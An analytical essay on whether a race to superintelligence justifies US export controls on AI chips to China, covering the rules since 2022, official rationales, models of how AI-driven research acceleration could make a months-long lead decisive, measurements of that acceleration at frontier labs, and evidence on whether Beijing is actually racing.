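# The race to superintelligence as a reason to control AI chips, and whether the controls slow China

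## The argument and the rules it is used to defend

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence. The restrictions are export controls, which forbid selling listed goods abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Officials have defended the controls on several grounds. The most ambitious is that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks. On this view, computing power decides who builds it first, so every advanced chip kept out of China lengthens the American lead.

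Friends and opponents of the argument describe it in much the same way. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Joe Biden, and a co-author, Tal Feldman, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that chip policy depends heavily on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off. For a world where superintelligence is achievable, they urged Washington to tighten the controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) recounts their article in order to disagree with it, and spells out the prize: a delay of a few years for China would bring American firms to superintelligence first and give the United States a permanent, decisive advantage. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

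1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Whichever country has it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is trying to get there.
4. Compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI, limits how fast anyone can get there.
5. Export controls cut China's compute by more than China can make up.

Therefore the controls preserve an American lead.

Some of these claims can be checked now, while others are forecasts. One can check whether China is trying to build superintelligence by looking at what Chinese leaders and companies say and, better, what they spend. Researchers can also measure how much a model improves when its developers use more computing power, but extending that trend to systems nobody has built is a forecast. The arrival date of superintelligence and the advantage it would bring are entirely forecasts. There is no precedent for the advantage, and the dispute is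 over whether a lead of some months could become permanent.

The fifth premise combines several claims, and most of the measurable evidence bears on it. Testing it requires counting the chips available to each country's developers, estimating how many Chinese developers get through smuggling or rental, and judging how fast Chinese factories can replace the rest. This is partly guesswork, because it involves comparison with a China that never faced controls. A more direct check on the whole argument is the lag, the number of months after a leading model's release before a Chinese model matches it. If the controls work as hoped, the lag should have grown since 2022, or at least shrunk less than it would have without them, though the second is much harder to show.

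The argument depends on timing more than its numbered form suggests, because the controls have to work in the years when superintelligence is within reach. If they hold China back for five years and superintelligence takes fifteen, the American lead gains nothing, and China may have used the five years to build its own chip industry. But the first premise is only a "may", so someone who thinks the stakes are enormous can accept fairly low odds of an early arrival and still want the controls. Brookings's case requires odds low enough to ignore. Its reason for thinking them that low, in February 2026, was that AI progress had stalled. That judgment now looks wrong. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in the same year the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do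 in cyberattacks.

Even a sound argument for a lead does not by itself justify a policy. A lead is worth having if the United States can do something useful with it, and keeping it has drawbacks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the controls, lists among the drawbacks lost revenue for chip companies, damage to cooperation on AI safety, and a stronger motive for Beijing to move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from.

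### Chips and the few companies that make them

Developers need compute to train models, to run the finished models (called inference), and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argued that the country with the most compute would be ahead in all three, and that each advantage would feed the others until rivals could hardly close the gap. The paper was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours stronger enforcement of chip controls.

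The controls target chips rather than ideas because ideas spread easily, while chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that roughly matched one OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier. CNAS repeats the common belief that DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's know-how, either by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties, which export licensing can do little to prevent.

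An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations in parallel, and a data centre links thousands of these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. American Action Forum, using figures from Stanford University, puts Nvidia's chips at 67 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, with Google's at 18 percent and Amazon's at 11 percent. Customers also find it hard to leave Nvidia because programmers write for its CUDA software platform, and those who switch have to solve many problems again that CUDA already handles for them.

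The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips Nvidia designs, using machines it buys from other companies. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines for this, and each costs more than $100 million, as Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, explains in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Across chipmaking equipment as a whole, American, European and Japanese firms account for 89 percent of the value added.

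AI chips also need fast memory. A processor does no work while it waits for data, so manufacturers stack layers of memory chips right beside it. *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that this high-bandwidth memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times as much as conventional memory, which delivers about 25 gigabytes. In 2023 the market was split between two South Korean companies, SK Hynix with 53 percent and Samsung with 38, and the American firm Micron, with 9.

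The advanced chip industry is unusually easy to regulate because it consists of a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment. A company that defied the rule would risk losing its supply of machines, spare parts and technicians.

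Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written for CSIS in October 2022, describes how the first rules used this position. Allen reasoned that blocking chip sales alone would have been self-defeating, because the money Chinese buyers used to send to Nvidia would have gone to Chinese designers and made them serious rivals. So the rules, which Allen called "strangling with an intent to kill", also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the components from which China might build such machines itself.

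The concentration makes it easy to control who can produce advanced chips, but harder to control who uses them. A dealer can resell a finished chip, and a data centre in a third country can rent it out by the hour.

### The rules since 2022

American pressure on China's chip industry predates the current rules on AI chips. Starting in 2018, the US government urged the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first one in 2019.

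- October 2022: BIS requires a licence, which it will presumptively refuse, to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. The chip rule covers only chips that pass two tests, one of processing power and one of how fast they exchange data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second or more).
- October 2023: BIS drops the data-exchange test, because Nvidia had slowed two chips, the A800 and H800, to stay under it. A test of processing power per area of silicon comes in, and the restrictions extend to 43 more countries.
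- December 2024: BIS bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China from the generation called HBM2E upward, and blacklists 140 more companies.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system with caps on how much compute most countries may import. In May 2025 the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: the administration bans sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. In August it reverses the ban in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.
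- December 2025: President Donald Trump announces that the government will license sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, subject to volume limits and a 25 percent payment.
- November 2026: BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, which people usually describe as Trump repealing it. BIS formally rescinded most of it only with the November 2026 rule, which took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

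The law firm describes a long expansion of the controls "in fits and starts", which seems fair. Many of the new restrictions were responses to workarounds. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall below the 2022 thresholds, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company did so for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In October 2023 she expected updates at least once a year, according to Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023). The loosening of 2025 had other causes. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person over the H20, arguing that America does better if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Yet the administration never abandoned the principle of denying China advanced chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that its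 stated policy still kept the most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, out of China, and that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying adversaries advanced compute.

Sullivan said of the H200 decision, "This decision is nuts". Many in Congress want statutes that a president could not waive so easily. American Action Forum describes four bills with bipartisan support. The Chip Security Act, which has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require safeguards to track advanced chips and would make companies report suspected misuse. The Remote Access Security Act, which the full House has passed, would extend export-control authority to computing that foreigners rent over the internet. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and would press allies to adopt the same restrictions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law and require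 the government to verify that buyers do not support hostile military or surveillance work. In mid-November 2026 senators were still pursuing their own measures on licences, tracking and allied equipment, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### What officials said they were doing

The two main official statements of autumn 2022 do not mention superintelligence. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) set out the new doctrine three weeks before the first rules. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale". He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible", because computing,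 like biotechnology and clean energy, multiplies progress everywhere else. The speech mentions artificial intelligence as one item in a list.

The Commerce Department gave more concrete reasons. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, speed up military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. They mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but tied it to surveillance and military modernization.

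According to Brookings, Miller instead traces the 2022 controls to a judgment inside the National Security Council, the president's security staff, that progress in AI would depend on the best chips, and calls this "the real cause". In the AI Frontiers essay, Miller adds that officials had been following research on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models become more capable as their developers train them with more compute. If the pattern held, whoever lacked the best chips would fall behind. On this account, a general campaign to keep China's chip industry behind became a deliberate attempt to constrain its AI in October 2022.

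This is a historian's reconstruction, but it fits the design of the rules, which singled out chips that work well in large clusters. It also fits the timing, since ChatGPT came out a month later and officials could not have been reacting to the public excitement about it. If the reconstruction is right, officials in 2022 accepted the superintelligence argument's premise about compute, but it does not show that they thought superintelligence was near or that its first owner would gain a permanent advantage. If anything, Miller's own explanation from February 2023 suggests they had other concerns. In Marketplace's *Inside the push to limit China's access to advanced chip-making tech* (2023), Miller said that the controls targeted the use of AI in espionage, signals intelligence and military systems.

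The Cairo Review gives a longer history. It says the idea that governments could steer AI by controlling compute began with researchers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, who worried about anyone misusing AI. Around 2021 and 2022, the worry narrowed to China and combined with an idea already popular in Washington, that the United States should exploit its control of critical points in supply chains. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that had promoted this strategy, took posts in the White House and the Commerce Department. Their presence makes it plausible that some officials were thinking about more than missiles and surveillance cameras, though it does not show what they believed.

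Brookings goes further and says that thinking about superintelligence led to the 2023 update and the diffusion rule. It quotes no official saying so, and BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives Chinese military modernization as the concern.

By November 2026 the vocabulary had changed. BIS (2026) announced its rule on rented computing as a measure about "super intelligence (SI) chips", although lawyers at Morrison Foerster still called the same goods advanced computing items. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text of the rule, which aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models". This wording is closer to the race argument than anything in the 2022 releases. But the new name does not establish what the chips can do, and the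 announcement gives familiar reasons for the rule, namely protecting national security and stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions.

### Grounds that need no superintelligence

Several other reasons for the controls would survive if superintelligence never came.

The oldest argument for the controls is military. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), argues that the United States should deny China advanced AI because China wants it for its armed forces. This argument doesn't depend on anyone winning a race to superintelligence, but it does need a reason to cut off Chinese companies as well as the army. In 2022 Allen argued that broad controls were needed because China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, and because narrower bans had failed. In 2015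 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution, but the university kept building world-class supercomputers with Intel chips it obtained through shell companies.

The Cairo Review replies that the firms building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that Washington misunderstands military-civil fusion. That may be true, but the Intel case suggests another problem. A military laboratory may need only a modest number of chips, and smugglers can deliver small quantities most easily. If smuggling continues, the controls could therefore fail to keep chips from the military while still holding back companies that need hundreds of thousands. If so, the controls are better suited to slowing frontier AI than to the purpose officials gave for them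 in 2022.

Surveillance and human rights are a separate reason for controls, and a partly moral one. A government may refuse to supply equipment for repression even when it doubts that refusing will stop the repression. Cyberattacks are a newer reason, and the restriction on Anthropic's models shows that officials will act on what an AI system can already do without waiting to see where the technology leads.

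Brookings concluded that a more relaxed policy is right if superintelligence is not imminent. That follows only if the military and human rights reasons are too weak to justify strict controls on their own, and FDD clearly thinks they are strong enough.

Unlike the other reasons for the controls, bargaining works against the race argument. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that under the second Trump administration the controls became something to trade in talks with Beijing, and cites the H20 deal as an example. Trump suggested in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed one set of restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Controls are useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to relax them, and someone who believes that a few months' lead could determine the course of the century would not offer to give it up for a better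 trade deal.

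## Why a lead of months is said to be decisive

The claim that a six-month lead in AI could be decisive depends on a feedback loop. A lead that short rarely matters in weapons, since an air force can fly the same fighter for forty years. But developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If better models speed up this work, their successors arrive sooner and speed it up again, a process called recursive self-improvement. The first developer to reach this stage would gain a growing lead in capability, even if its rival stayed the same number of months behind. The leader's government would then have time to use its better AI for weapons, defences and economic output before the rival had anything comparable.

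### Two developers six months apart

Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader on the same path. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable, so the follower neither catches up nor falls further behind.

Now suppose each doubling of capability takes 20 percent less time than the last, because better models do more of the research. The first doubling takes six months, the second 4.8 and the third 3.84, so the first *n* doublings take 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months in total. Both developers start at a capability of 1, but the follower starts six months after the leader.

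| Months since the leader began | Leader's advantage, fixed doubling time | Leader's capability, shrinking doubling time | Follower's capability, shrinking doubling time | Leader's advantage, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2× | 2 | 1 | 2× |
| 12 | 2× | 4.9 | 2 | 2.4× |
| 18 | 2× | 17 | 4.9 | 3.5× |
| 24 | 2× | 148 | 17 | 8.6× |
| 27 | 2× | 1,277 | 42 | 30× |

At month 27 the follower is still six months behind, but the leader is thirty times as capable. The formula also gives infinite capability at month 30, which is impossible, so some limit, such as chips, electricity or the time experiments take, has to slow progress before then. If progress stops at month 18, the leader's advantage peaks at 3.5 times and the follower catches up by month 24. For a six-month lead to be decisive, then, the loop has to run for a good while before it hits a limit, and the leader has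 to act while the advantage lasts.

Chip controls could also slow the follower's progress. If each of its doublings takes 25% longer than the leader's, a gap that began at six months grows to eleven months by the fifth doubling.

Capability has no natural unit, but one measure is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, judged by how long they take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that this length was doubling every seven months and later about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is the only time the doubling time has clearly shrunk. Nobody knows whether an AI that can complete tasks eight times as long on its own is eight times as useful to a military.

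### From the Gulf War to 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

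Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch. The claim about "mere months" applies only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is the weakest part of the argument that a lead of months would be decisive. The coalition that fought Iraq had spent years building its smart bombs and training crews to drop them. A country that designed a perfect missile shield would still have to build it, and its rival would probably notice. A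 first strike would also require near-certainty that no warhead would survive, which is hard to get from equipment that nobody has used in a war.

Hacking could move much faster, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them into attacks on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. That would have been a serious advantage, and a few months would have been enough to use it, but it would have been temporary because defenders with similar models can patch the same flaws.

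In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips, which he expected American companies to have. If China had them too, both countries would have such models, and China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Because AI can help to make smarter AI, Amodei wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether the United States and its allies would remain the only ones with such models.

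Aschenbrenner, the most famous advocate of the decisive lead, was much less sure that chips would decide the race. He thought China could make good AI chips with older manufacturing methods, build power stations faster than America, and steal algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories, so he did not expect chip controls alone to preserve the lead. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his essay's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

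In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has no equivalent of a major American release until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the controls still have gaps or have been loosened, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad.

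Anthropic therefore treats a lead of months as the bad outcome. It also expects a continuing contest with no finish line, over how capable each country's models are, how widely its economy uses them, how much of the world buys them, and how well its politics survives the disruption. The company thinks a large lead could last because, as CNAS argued, more compute also yields better methods, and it expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, because the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

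Sullivan and Feldman are more cautious about the same loop. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether progress will level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing. The answers to these three questions combine into eight possible worlds. They write that even a narrow lead could prove decisive if superintelligence is achievable. But they treat a lead that reinforces itself until nobody can catch up as an extreme case, and they don't assume it will happen.

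They advise planning for the most likely world, insuring against the worst one, and looking for policies that a government can reverse if it has guessed wrong. The last point partly favours the controls, because Washington can grant a licence next year but can't easily get back chips that have already been sold. But if China responds by building a better chip industry, Washington can't reverse that either.

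### The plateau reply

In February 2026, Brookings predicted that AI progress would plateau. It argued that adding data, parameters and compute was yielding only modest gains on selected benchmarks, and that further progress would come from useful applications, such as tools for programmers, lawyers and bankers. It also argued that the models had become commodities that differed in little but price and ease of use. If this is right, being six months behind is only a small disadvantage.

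By the autumn there was little sign that AI progress had hit a limit. In October, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or advanced 372 mathematics problems. Later that month, according to The New York Times, the company's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. Researchers had built many other results on it. In December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

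Models that had stopped improving in February would not have produced these results. But the results are weaker evidence for superintelligence than for continued progress. In mathematics a computer can check an answer, which makes it unusually good for training and testing AI. Sullivan and Feldman's alternative to superintelligence is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which may be superb at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgment or physical work, and whose progress eventually hits limits for a time. A defender of the Brookings position could accept all the proofs and argue instead that AI will develop in this way.

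In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with scale, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. In Segal's account, whether a lead of months would matter geopolitically before then depends less on any single achievement than on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

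### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for a system that could design and build its successor with no human involvement, not for the help that AI now gives researchers. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet". But the feedback loop can start before AI is fully autonomous, as long as AI makes researchers faster and each generation makes them faster still.

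The most careful outside measurement comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, staffing and compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

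The estimate is less certain than that interval implies. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

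If a doubling that used to take six months now takes three, a six-month lead is worth a fourfold advantage instead of a twofold one, but the advantage does not keep growing. The explosive growth in the bottom rows of the table requires the speed to keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculates that if it did, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. That result depends on continued acceleration, and METR's estimate describes only one acceleration at one company.

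In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. To "lead" means to do most of a task from general instructions while a human supervises, and no category of work was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

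A model graded its own contribution, which is a problem, but a bigger one is that a share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. But if researchers spend half their time on something other than code, and that half gets no faster, even instant code can at most double their output, a point raised in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

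In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. On November 29, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

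Something may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking partly of the release schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. Faster releases need not mean that capability is growing faster. An index tracked over time is better evidence of that than an executive's remark about the company's own products, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs by itself.

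Judging what to try next is also a large part of research, though a lesser achievement than inventing a method. Anthropic tested whether Claude or human researchers would choose the better next step at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, The Next Web reports.

On this evidence, AI does much of the work of AI research and speeds it up noticeably, perhaps by a factor of 1.4 to 2 at the company that outsiders have examined most closely. This makes the reply that progress will plateau look wrong, and it makes a lead of months worth more than it was in 2024. But the evidence falls well short of showing that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

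### Spreading AI and copying it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the foremost economic power, in large part because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and, over decades, put machine tools to work in one industry after another. If AI follows the same pattern, a country will gain little from inventing the best model six months early and far more from having many competent users.

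Those who think a lead would be decisive can reply that an AI as capable as a good engineer, unlike a machine tool, could redesign a factory or train its staff, and so might spread much faster than electricity did. Its spread would still depend on construction crews, permits and customers' trust. Ding's argument therefore seems strongest for economic power and weakest for cyberattacks, where one government agency with a superior model can do harm before the rest of the economy has adopted AI. Anthropic accepts much of the argument, since in its second scenario China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster, even though its models are slightly worse. Chips would still matter if Ding is right, because serving AI to a whole economy takes a great many of them.

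The other objection is that leads vanish because followers copy. According to the subtitle of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, neither America nor China "can achieve true tech ...". DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Followers can learn from published research, hire people who know the methods, steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or train on its outputs. Sullivan and Feldman write that where copying is easy, the contest becomes one over deployment. Chip controls would then be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, and otherwise a way to gain time.

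Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had been lucky in its timing. Reasoning models were new, so developers could make huge gains for very little money, and several companies could briefly do equally well. He expected companies without enough chips to drop out as training runs came to cost billions. By Anthropic's account, this had not happened sixteen months later, when the company put the American lead at "at least several months". Anthropic blames smuggled and rented chips and copying from American models, which makes the prediction hard to test.

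Rapid self-improvement would make copying less useful. A follower who needs four months to reproduce each breakthrough stays close to the leader when breakthroughs come once a year, but is several behind when they come every month. A leader can also keep its best model to itself and use it only for research, so that rivals have no outputs to learn from and have to steal the weights. Aschenbrenner warned that China could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion. But China would need chips to run the researcher, and the more chips it had, the more copies it could run.

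## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

In his warning, Aschenbrenner assumes that Beijing would want an automated AI researcher badly enough to steal one and use it as intensively as it could. American officials often take this for granted. The third premise of the case for chip controls is that China is trying to build superintelligence, and people usually imply it by saying that the two countries are in a "race".

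Two countries working on the same technology are racing only if both want the same thing, each goes faster because of the other, and their governments put resources into winning. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. People often cite evidence of the race between companies as proof of a race between the superpowers.

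Much of the evidence is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. A company can want AGI as a very good product without expecting an intelligence explosion, as some Chinese companies seem to do.

### What Washington and Silicon Valley want

The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A year later, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026).

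Officials have disagreed about what winning the race would mean. After the release of ChatGPT, key people in the Biden administration began to worry that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good. Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior staff in January 2025 wrote that the administration had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

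By November 2026 the talk had moved back toward superintelligence. BIS was writing rules about "super intelligence chips", and Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). So the American government has pursued the goal in some years and dismissed it in others.

The US government has also spent little of its own money on AI. The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from $800 million in 2021. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly without needing encouragement. The government contributes in other ways, by removing regulatory and permitting obstacles for the companies and by holding China back. R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that the race looked more like "a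 rationalization of policy" than the reason for most of it. He thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it has political and economic force of its own.

American AI companies clearly aim to build superintelligence. Several of them exist to build AGI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI to be building its own successor without human help by 2028. It is much less clear that they are hurrying because of China. Without any Chinese competitors, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said on the same podcast that competition between American developers drives their spending on data centres.

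AI companies often cite China when they want something from the government. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, Transformer reports. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times, in support of every request it makes. The threat may still be real, but these statements are poor evidence of what China is doing. Chinese documents and spending are better evidence.

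### What Beijing is paying for

China's broadest AI policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) are for how widely AI is used. Smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The State Council wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, disaster response, the carbon market and government tenders. The document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. But the State Council also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be just as useful for building a superintelligence as for running AI assistants in hospitals.

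China's five-year plan of March 2026 encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious idea, and Transformer reads the phrase as cautious and uncommitted. Zilan Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan names general-purpose large models separately, so the term now has to refer to something else. That seems right, but "explore" is a weak verb for a Chinese plan, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for believing that AGI is coming and will change everything.

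China's leaders have at least heard the case for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it.

According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to gather the country's scarce AI chips and give them to its best developers. One would expect it to do so if it were racing to superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the AI Plus initiative fits how the party saw AI six years earlier. The government is spending heavily on other things. A key target of its new $138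 billion venture capital fund is "embodied AI", which mostly means robots.

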